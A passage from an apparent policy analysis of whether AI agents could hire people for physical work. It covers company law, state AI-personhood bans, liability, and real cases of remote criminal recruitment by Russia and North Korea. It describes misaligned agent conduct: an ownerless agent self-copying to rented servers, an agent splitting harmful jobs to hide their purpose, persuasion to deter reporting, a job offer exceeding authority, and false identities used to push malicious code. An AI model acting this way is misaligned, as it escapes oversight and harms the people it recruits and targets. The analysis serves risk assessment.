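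LoPucki quotes Bayern's example of software that runs a network of vending machines. It hires people to install and stock the machines, checks that they have done the work and pays them in Bitcoin. LoPucki adds that hired people could also open bank accounts, hold interviews and appear in court for the company. He expects somebody to create such entities once the technology is good enough, for reasons ranging from charity and curiosity to terrorism. He thinks they would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program.

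LoPucki also complains that most US states let people form companies anonymously. Congress tried to change this in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Reform is harder because states compete for company fees and taxes, which supplied 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004.

The bank's identity check is a more practical obstacle. Two LLCs that own each other have no human owner to report, but the bank still requires the name of an individual who runs the company, so such a company probably needs a human representative. The software could hire a manager for that role, but investigators would then have somebody to question. The manager would also have to explain the company's ownership to the bank, which could refuse the company as a customer.

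Bayern himself points out that an organiser could more easily give a false name for the member or lie about who makes the decisions, because operating agreements are private. Using a real person who agrees to be the owner on paper would be safer still. Neither method needs a clever reading of the LLC statutes, so an agent setting up a company would have little reason to wait for a court to decide between Bayern and Scherer.

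Arbel and his co-authors (2026) propose making AI systems easier to hold to account through "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, so that there is always an owner to trace. The company would own the computing power and other resources its AIs need. The AIs should then avoid conduct that could lead a court to seize those resources, and should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. This might work for an agent that expects to stay in business, but it gives little protection against one that needs its money for a single plan and doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards.

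### States that deny AI personhood

Several states have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws. It lists Tennessee's bill as still pending in June, but FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows that the bill became law on 28 April 2026. Some of the other bills listed as pending may also have advanced or failed.

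| State | Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood ban | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Personhood ban | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Personhood ban | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94 to 2; not law |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Pending in June 2026 |
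| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Similar bills | Listed as pending in June 2026 |

Oklahoma's bill last moved on 21 April, according to Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that he may bring back some of his AI proposals.

The sponsors had various aims, mostly unrelated to hiring. Maynard said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he mentioned people who want to marry their AI companions. The Washington bill, which lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) comes closest to hiring, because it mentions companies that have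 appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

Most of these laws should make little difference to an agent that hires people, because software was not a legal person before they passed. Companies still are, and in Bayern's method the LLC signs the contract, so a state can deny that the program is a person and still enforce the electrician's claim against the company. A ban might stop a program from formally serving as a company's manager if the statute requires a manager to be a person, but Bayern's operating agreement doesn't give the program that title.

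Ohio's bill would go further by prohibiting an AI system from holding a leadership position in a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary (Strohacker, 2025). The leadership ban is aimed at something close to Bayern's arrangement, though a human figurehead could hide such an arrangement. Several other states have instead changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely by code (Reyes, 2021). Wyoming, for example, passed a law in 2021 that let certain blockchain-based companies describe themselves as algorithmically managed.

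### When an instruction causes harm

Suppose the agent tells the electrician to leave the power on while he works, because shutting it off would interrupt the company's servers. He gets a severe shock, and the fault starts a fire that damages a neighbour's office. The electrician and the neighbour could each make claims against several parties.

The software company is the obvious defendant because it chose the agent, gave it access to money and benefited from its work. A British Columbia tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has also barred businesses that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

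The neighbour may still have to show that the company was careless, for example because it let the agent give safety instructions that nobody checked. If a human employee had carelessly given the same instruction in the course of the job, the company would normally be liable even if the company itself had done nothing wrong. Courts have not clearly decided whether the same rule applies to AI agents. If they treat the agent as a tool, a company that replaced a human site manager with software could owe less to the people it harmed.

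The electrician is probably partly responsible too. A licensed tradesman should know when working on a live circuit is unsafe, and the customer's instructions are a poor excuse for endangering the neighbours. An untrained person who found the job on an app would have a better excuse. Someone who knowingly helps with a crime can be charged no matter who gave the order, as prosecutions of people hired by remote principals have shown.

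The developer of the AI model is harder to sue. The maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but that was an early ruling in one case. The EU's revised product-liability law includes software and applies to products sold from December 2026. Claimants there must still show that the product was defective, which is difficult if the agent usually gives sound advice and the company using it ignored the developer's warnings.

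A gig platform will usually argue that it only introduced the customer to the worker. The argument is more convincing for a noticeboard than for a service that sets the price, chooses the worker and tracks the job. American platforms can sometimes also rely on a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It is unclear how far this law protects a platform whose own AI system rewrites the instructions before the worker sees them.

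### An agent that works openly for a company

When an agent's owner has approved the hire, the law adds cost and some delay but rarely prevents it. An agent in the position of Luna, which recruits for Andon Labs, can do nearly everything a human purchasing manager can. Its owner must first set up the accounts, insurance and tax registrations, which might take days or weeks for a new company. The agent can then hire contractors in any trade that doesn't require the customer to hold a special permit. The fifth premise holds in this case for large projects as well as small ones.

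### An agent that exceeds its owner's instructions

The Anthropic employee to whom Claudius offered a security job could easily have checked whether Claudius had authority to hire, so a claim for the pay would have been weak. A stranger who received the same offer from a company address and did a week's work would have a much stronger claim. Courts often hold a company to its human agents' promises if an outsider reasonably believed the agents had authority. They could reach the same result for software by treating the offer as the company's own act. The company might also owe the difference between the offered pay and California's minimum wage.

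Courts find it harder to handle mistakes that no person made. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price, after asking what the programmer had known when writing the program. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. But the people who build and use an AI agent may never have thought about a deal like the one it makes, so a court can learn little from their knowledge about what the agent was trying to do.

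The worker also can't easily tell whether the agent has its owner's permission. Agents can book people on RentAHuman through MCP. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that standards such as MCP help systems work together but don't establish trustworthy delegation. A correctly formatted booking could still be one that the owner would have forbidden.

The law restrains this kind of agent mostly through the company that owns it, and mostly after the agent has acted. Once the company gets a bill for something it didn't want, it has good reason to cancel the agent's card and limit what the agent can sign. Until then, the agent can keep hiring. With a monthly card limit of $5,000, it could buy 100 hours of work at $50 an hour before anyone had to notice. That is enough for many errands but not for a construction project, which would take months, with the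 company receiving a steady flow of invoices and official letters.

### An agent with no owner in control

The law is least settled when nobody controls the agent, for example when it has copied itself to rented servers and pays for them in cryptocurrency. Nobody is using it as a tool, so section 9 may not make its promises binding on anyone. The program can't own its money, and it is unclear who does. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses how property law could deal with AI that nobody can trace to an owner. Existing doctrines can give abandoned property to whoever first takes possession of it, or to the owner of something it is attached to, but they suit a lost boat better than a program that copies itself and earns an income.

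Courts may reject the claim that nobody is responsible. In 2023 a US federal court ordered Ooki DAO, a trading venture that ran on code and had no conventional management, to pay a penalty of $643,542. The court treated it as an association of the people who held its voting tokens. Prosecutors and claimants would likewise look for people behind an apparently ownerless agent, starting with whoever launched it. LoPucki warns that prosecutors might be unable to prove intent if that person set only a general goal, such as making money, and the program chose the crime. A court might still convict the person of recklessness.

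Even if a court holds the agent's company liable, the victim may get very little. If the electrician wins $500,000 from an LLC that has $20,000, he can recover at most 4 per cent of the award from it. Ordinary employers are also tempted to keep little money in their companies, but they usually want to stay in business and out of prison, while an agent may need the company for only one job.

An ownerless agent that wants a parcel moved can therefore mostly ignore the law. The courier gets paid and has no reason to sue, so nobody tests whether the contract is valid. Larger projects are harder. To put up a building, the agent would need land, permits, insurance, a bank account and contractors, who would want to know whom they could sue. It could get all of these through a company with a person nominally in charge. That person would take on legal risks for a client that could disappear without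 warning, and might reasonably demand a lot of money or report the arrangement to the police.

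## Whether hired people refuse, notice or report

The sixth premise of the hiring argument is that people do what the agent asks. How likely this is depends on what they know about the job. A courier hired to take a box across Leeds rarely asks what it is for. The courier will almost certainly deliver a printer that an office has ordered, and will probably deliver a laptop meant for defrauding an employer if the job looks innocent and the courier can't know about the fraud. It is doubtful that the courier will deliver the laptop if the customer admits that it is stolen and offers extra money for silence.

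### Why openly criminal work is hard to buy

Many people already do lawful work for clients they know nothing about. A temporary worker may know the company whose goods they pack only by the name on the boxes, and a mystery shopper may never learn who ordered the visit. These workers risk little beyond not being paid, so an agent that pays can hire from most of the ordinary labour market.

Someone who sells openly criminal work can't advertise under a real name, collect public reviews or sue a customer. The buyer can't sue either, and can't easily tell a genuine seller from a cheat or a police officer. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in 2009 that online markets in stolen card details suffer badly from this problem. Buyers who expect cheating offer less, so genuine sellers leave and cheats make up more of the market. Besa Mafia, a website that advertised contract killings, took customers'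 money but carried out no killings. Its messages later reached the police, who arrested some of the customers.

The risks of arrest and fraud can make a criminal errand cost far more than a lawful one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lawful errand costs $50. A worker who knows that the errand is criminal sees a 2 per cent chance of arrest and would want $100,000 to accept the consequences, so the price rises by $2,000. If six in ten sellers disappear with the money, the buyer pays 2.5 times on average to get one finished job. The total is $5,125, about a hundred times the price of the lawful errand. Offering more may not help much, because a high price also attracts cheats.

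A buyer with harmful aims therefore has good reason to make a job look lawful and post it where ordinary workers will see it, as some customers did with abusive listings on RentAHuman.

### Taking orders from a machine

Some people may refuse even lawful work because the customer is an AI system. Experiments with robots give mixed evidence. In a small Canadian study from 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues had either a person or a small humanoid robot tell volunteers to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious job, and urge them to go on when they objected. Of those instructed by the person, 86 per cent continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those instructed by the robot. In a Polish study that Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues published in 2023, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Nine in ten followed every instruction, both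 when a robot gave the instructions and when a human did.

The volunteers in both studies were in a university laboratory and presumably thought the researchers were responsible for whatever happened. Workers who get a message from an AI agent may similarly assume that a company is responsible for the agent. That would make them more willing to accept the job, but they might reconsider if they learned that nobody was responsible.

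People also refuse some instructions from other people. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, participants reported die rolls on behalf of someone who earned more when the reported numbers were higher. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the participants fully complied, while AI models mostly did. An agent may therefore get less obedience from the people it hires than from other software.

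### Dividing a job to hide its purpose

An agent can try to avoid refusals by splitting a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. One person rents a room, another collects a delivery and a third photographs a door, and none of them knows enough to object. The US atomic bomb project in the Second World War worked partly this way. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Several people passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, but the most valuable informants, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, knew the purpose of the work. The government could also vet its staff, house many of them in closed towns and threaten them with prison, none of which an agent that hires strangers can do.

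The drawback of dividing the work is that every added person is another possible witness. If each of n people independently reports the project with probability p, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − p)^n

| Chance that each person reports | Nobody reports, 10 people | Nobody reports, 100 people | Nobody reports, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
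| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost nil |

Dividing a project among more workers helps keep it secret only if it makes each worker much less likely to report it. Suppose one person could do the whole job but would understand it, and would have a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If the agent uses 20 people instead, a report is less likely only if each person's chance of reporting is below about 1.1 per cent.

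Somebody also has to assemble the parts, and that person sees much more than the other workers. An agent without a body can't assemble physical parts itself. If each of 100 workers has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reports is 90 per cent. Adding an assembler with a 30 per cent chance of reporting lowers it to 63 per cent.

Estimates of p vary widely. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets to estimate the chance that a person involved in a conspiracy reveals it. His paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put it at about four in a million per year. At that rate, even 1,000 people would almost certainly stay silent for a year. But Grimes chose assumptions that favoured secrecy, and he counted everyone in large organisations, many of whom probably knew nothing about the secret.

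Evidence from workplace fraud suggests that people report more often than that. In its 2024 survey of fraud cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and that about half of the tips came from employees. However, the frauds had typically gone on for a year before anyone detected them, so a tip that took as long would come too late to stop a plan that takes a week.

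### When the witnesses influence each other

The formula assumes that workers decide independently. That is unlikely when a single agent hires them all, because they may all hear the same cover story. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the story convinces everyone and nobody reports. If it fails, each worker has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. The average probability that a worker reports is 1 per cent, the same as in the third row of the table, but the chance that all 100 workers stay silent is now about 90 per cent instead of 37 per cent. When everyone's suspicions depend on the same thing, extra witnesses add much less risk than the formula implies.

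Contact between workers can make them more likely to notice a problem. The person who rented the room and the person who photographed the door might each know nothing worth reporting, but become alarmed if they meet. A hundred workers form 4,950 possible pairs, so an agent would want to keep them apart. But most physical projects require people to share a site and talk to each other.

Witnesses who know about each other may also leave the reporting to somebody else. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each acted independently with a probability of 31 per cent, the chance that none of them would help is 0.69^5, or 16 per cent, about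 the same as the 15 per cent chance that a lone listener would not help. The emergency was obvious, though. A worker who merely finds a job odd has less reason to call the police, and the police have less reason to act on the call.

### Sabotage by people hired from a distance

The closest real cases to an agent with harmful aims hiring people are those in which humans hire strangers in other countries. Western officials say that Russia has done this on a large scale since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, often recruiting them online. By December 2025, the Associated Press had counted 145 disruptive incidents across Europe that officials link to Russia (Insurance Journal, 2025). *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC, gives 151 incidents up to February 2026.

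Other counts are much lower. *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, that confirmed 52 cases between January 2022 and March 2025, requiring at least three credible sources for each. Researchers at Leiden University found 63 operations between 2022 and 2024 and classed 36 of them as sabotage. The counts cover different periods and use different standards for blaming Russia. The true number could be higher than any of these, because investigators often can't establish who ordered an attack.

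ICCT and GLOBSEC identified 172 people who took part. About 95 per cent were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and only one case involved operatives of the Russian security services. Money motivated nearly all of them, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin. About half had travelled to the target country for the job, and most of them received only a few hundred euros, while committed supporters often got several thousand.

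A few hundred euros is very little for a serious crime, and far below the price in the invented example. Many of the recruits were poor, in debt or out of work. Bryjka and colleagues report that several of those arrested told investigators they had not known they were working for Russia. People under arrest have a reason to claim this, but Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage* also describes recruits as often unaware of their employer. People who underestimate the danger ask for too little money, so criminal labour is expensive mainly when the person hired understands the risk.

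Most known acts caused minimal damage, according to Associated Press findings reported in Ukrinform's *Russia wants to drain Europe's resources with its sabotage actions*. But responding to them can burden the target countries far more than the damage does. Poland deployed 10,000 troops to protect its infrastructure after a November 2025 incident in which nobody was hurt. *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (Redstall, 2025) reports that European intelligence services now spend as much time on Russian interference as on terrorism.

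Plots often succeed once people have agreed to take part, but the success rate doesn't show how easy it was to get them to agree. The earlier joint report, ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. United24 Media's *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* reports that 89 of these succeeded and the authorities foiled 21, a success rate of 81 per cent. The data leave out anyone who ignored an offer, took the money and did nothing, or went to the police before there was a plot to record. If ten people turned down a job for every one who accepted, the rate would still be 81 per cent.

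The number of people who worked together is more informative. About 90 per cent of the 172 acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group, so each had a companion who could have reported the plan. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) covers 145 people, coincidentally the same number as the Associated Press count of incidents, and finds that more than a third of them took part in several operations. Many companions must therefore have kept quiet for at least a while. They were guilty too, which gave them a strong reason to stay silent that an unsuspecting courier wouldn't have.

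The people who did the work have borne most of the legal consequences. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a single plot, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation says recruits get no support from Moscow after an arrest. *Russia's low-level agents* (Schuurman) describes networks with several layers between the officers and the recruits, apparently so that Moscow can deny involvement. The officers' carelessness sometimes exposes the connection. European governments can then blame Russia publicly, but they can't easily arrest an officer who stays in Russia.

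### The laptops in Christina Chapman's house

North Korea has hired Americans for a less violent purpose. Its IT workers take remote jobs at US companies under false identities and send their pay home. They need somebody in the United States to receive the companies' laptops and keep them running, so that the work appears to come from inside the country. An AI agent would want similar help from a hired person, who could provide a home address and do physical tasks.

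Christina Chapman did this at her homes in Minnesota and Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. The scheme reached 309 US companies and generated more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She received $176,850, about 1 per cent of that. Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* that Chapman had so much work at one point that she hired two assistants. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay back her fees.

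Chapman told the FBI that she hadn't known North Korea was involved. Her lawyers said she did not fully understand that the work was illegal, and that it had let her support her sick mother. But PC Gamer's *Remote IT worker scam involving 90 laptops and stolen identities* quotes a message in which she asked her contacts to find someone else to fill in some employment forms, because she could go to federal prison for falsifying them. She still offered to mail the forms. She refused one task but neither left nor reported the scheme, which shows that a hired person can be suspicious and still be useful to the buyer.

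Chapman's pay looks poor in hindsight. If somebody would want $100,000 for each year in prison, 8.5 years would cost them $850,000, plus the lost fees. Taking $176,850 would then make sense only if the chance of getting caught was below about 17 per cent. Chapman may have judged the risk to be lower than that, or not thought about it this way.

Courts have since sentenced other helpers. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) covers Kejia Wang, who supervised at least five people with laptops in their homes, and Zhenxing Wang, one of them. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* covers Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot, who worked separately.

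| Helpers | Period | Known pay | Raised by the schemes | Prison sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 2020–23 | $176,850 | More than $17 million | 102 months | IRS |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–24 | Nearly $700,000, shared with other helpers | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months | Help Net Security |
| Prince and Knoot | 2020–24 and 2022–23 | $89,000 to Prince | More than $1.2 million in total | 18 months each | ITPro |

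The Knoot operation lasted about a year and the others three or four. All these helpers were eventually caught, but a table like this can't include anyone who hasn't been. The companies' checks mattered as well as the helpers' actions. In Chapman's case, the workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, which discovered the attempts because they checked applicants more carefully, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*.

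That indictment lists Chapman's three overseas co-defendants only under aliases. In 2024, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the three, according to Nextgov's *North Korean IT workers tried getting jobs in government agencies* (2024). On the day of Chapman's sentencing, it offered up to $15 million for information leading to the arrest of seven North Koreans accused of raising money for the regime, according to CyberScoop's *US offers $15 million reward for info on North Korean nationals*. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes another reward, offered on the day prosecutors announced the Wangs' sentences. These rewards suggest that the United States finds the people abroad much harder to reach than their American helpers.

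Losing helpers has not ended the business, which is worth up to $600 million a year according to UN estimates cited by Gerut. In September 2026, federal agents targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). Prosecutors also announced the arrests of two Americans and charges against several Chinese and North Korean nationals. More than 70 companies were affected, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026).

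An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". An AI agent that depended on hired helpers would be vulnerable too, since investigators who find a helper also find messages, addresses and payments. Russia and North Korea can protect their own officers, replace lost helpers and wait. But an agent that runs on rented servers has no country to protect it, and its operators or hosts could switch it off once investigators traced the messages to it.

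### An agent that can answer objections

A worker who hesitates may ask the agent what the job is for, and a persuasive answer could make the worker less likely to report it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If persuasion cut each worker's chance of reporting from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance that none of 100 workers reported would rise from 37 to 61 per cent.

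Donating to charity is lawful and most people approve of it, so the study is weak evidence that an AI could talk somebody into a crime. It is more relevant to a worker who has doubts about a job that looks legal. But a persuasive conversation leaves a written record, which a worker who later becomes suspicious can show to the police.

Some people refuse despite pressure. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described an AI agent that used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes go into software that anyone may use and inspect, and this one rejected the code. Unlike a courier with a sealed box, the maintainer could read the code, and checking it was part of the job.

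Checks like these can fail too. Somebody using a false identity spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, and then added a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in 2024 after he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He had no role in the project, so a calculation based only on the people the intruder had dealt with would have left him out.
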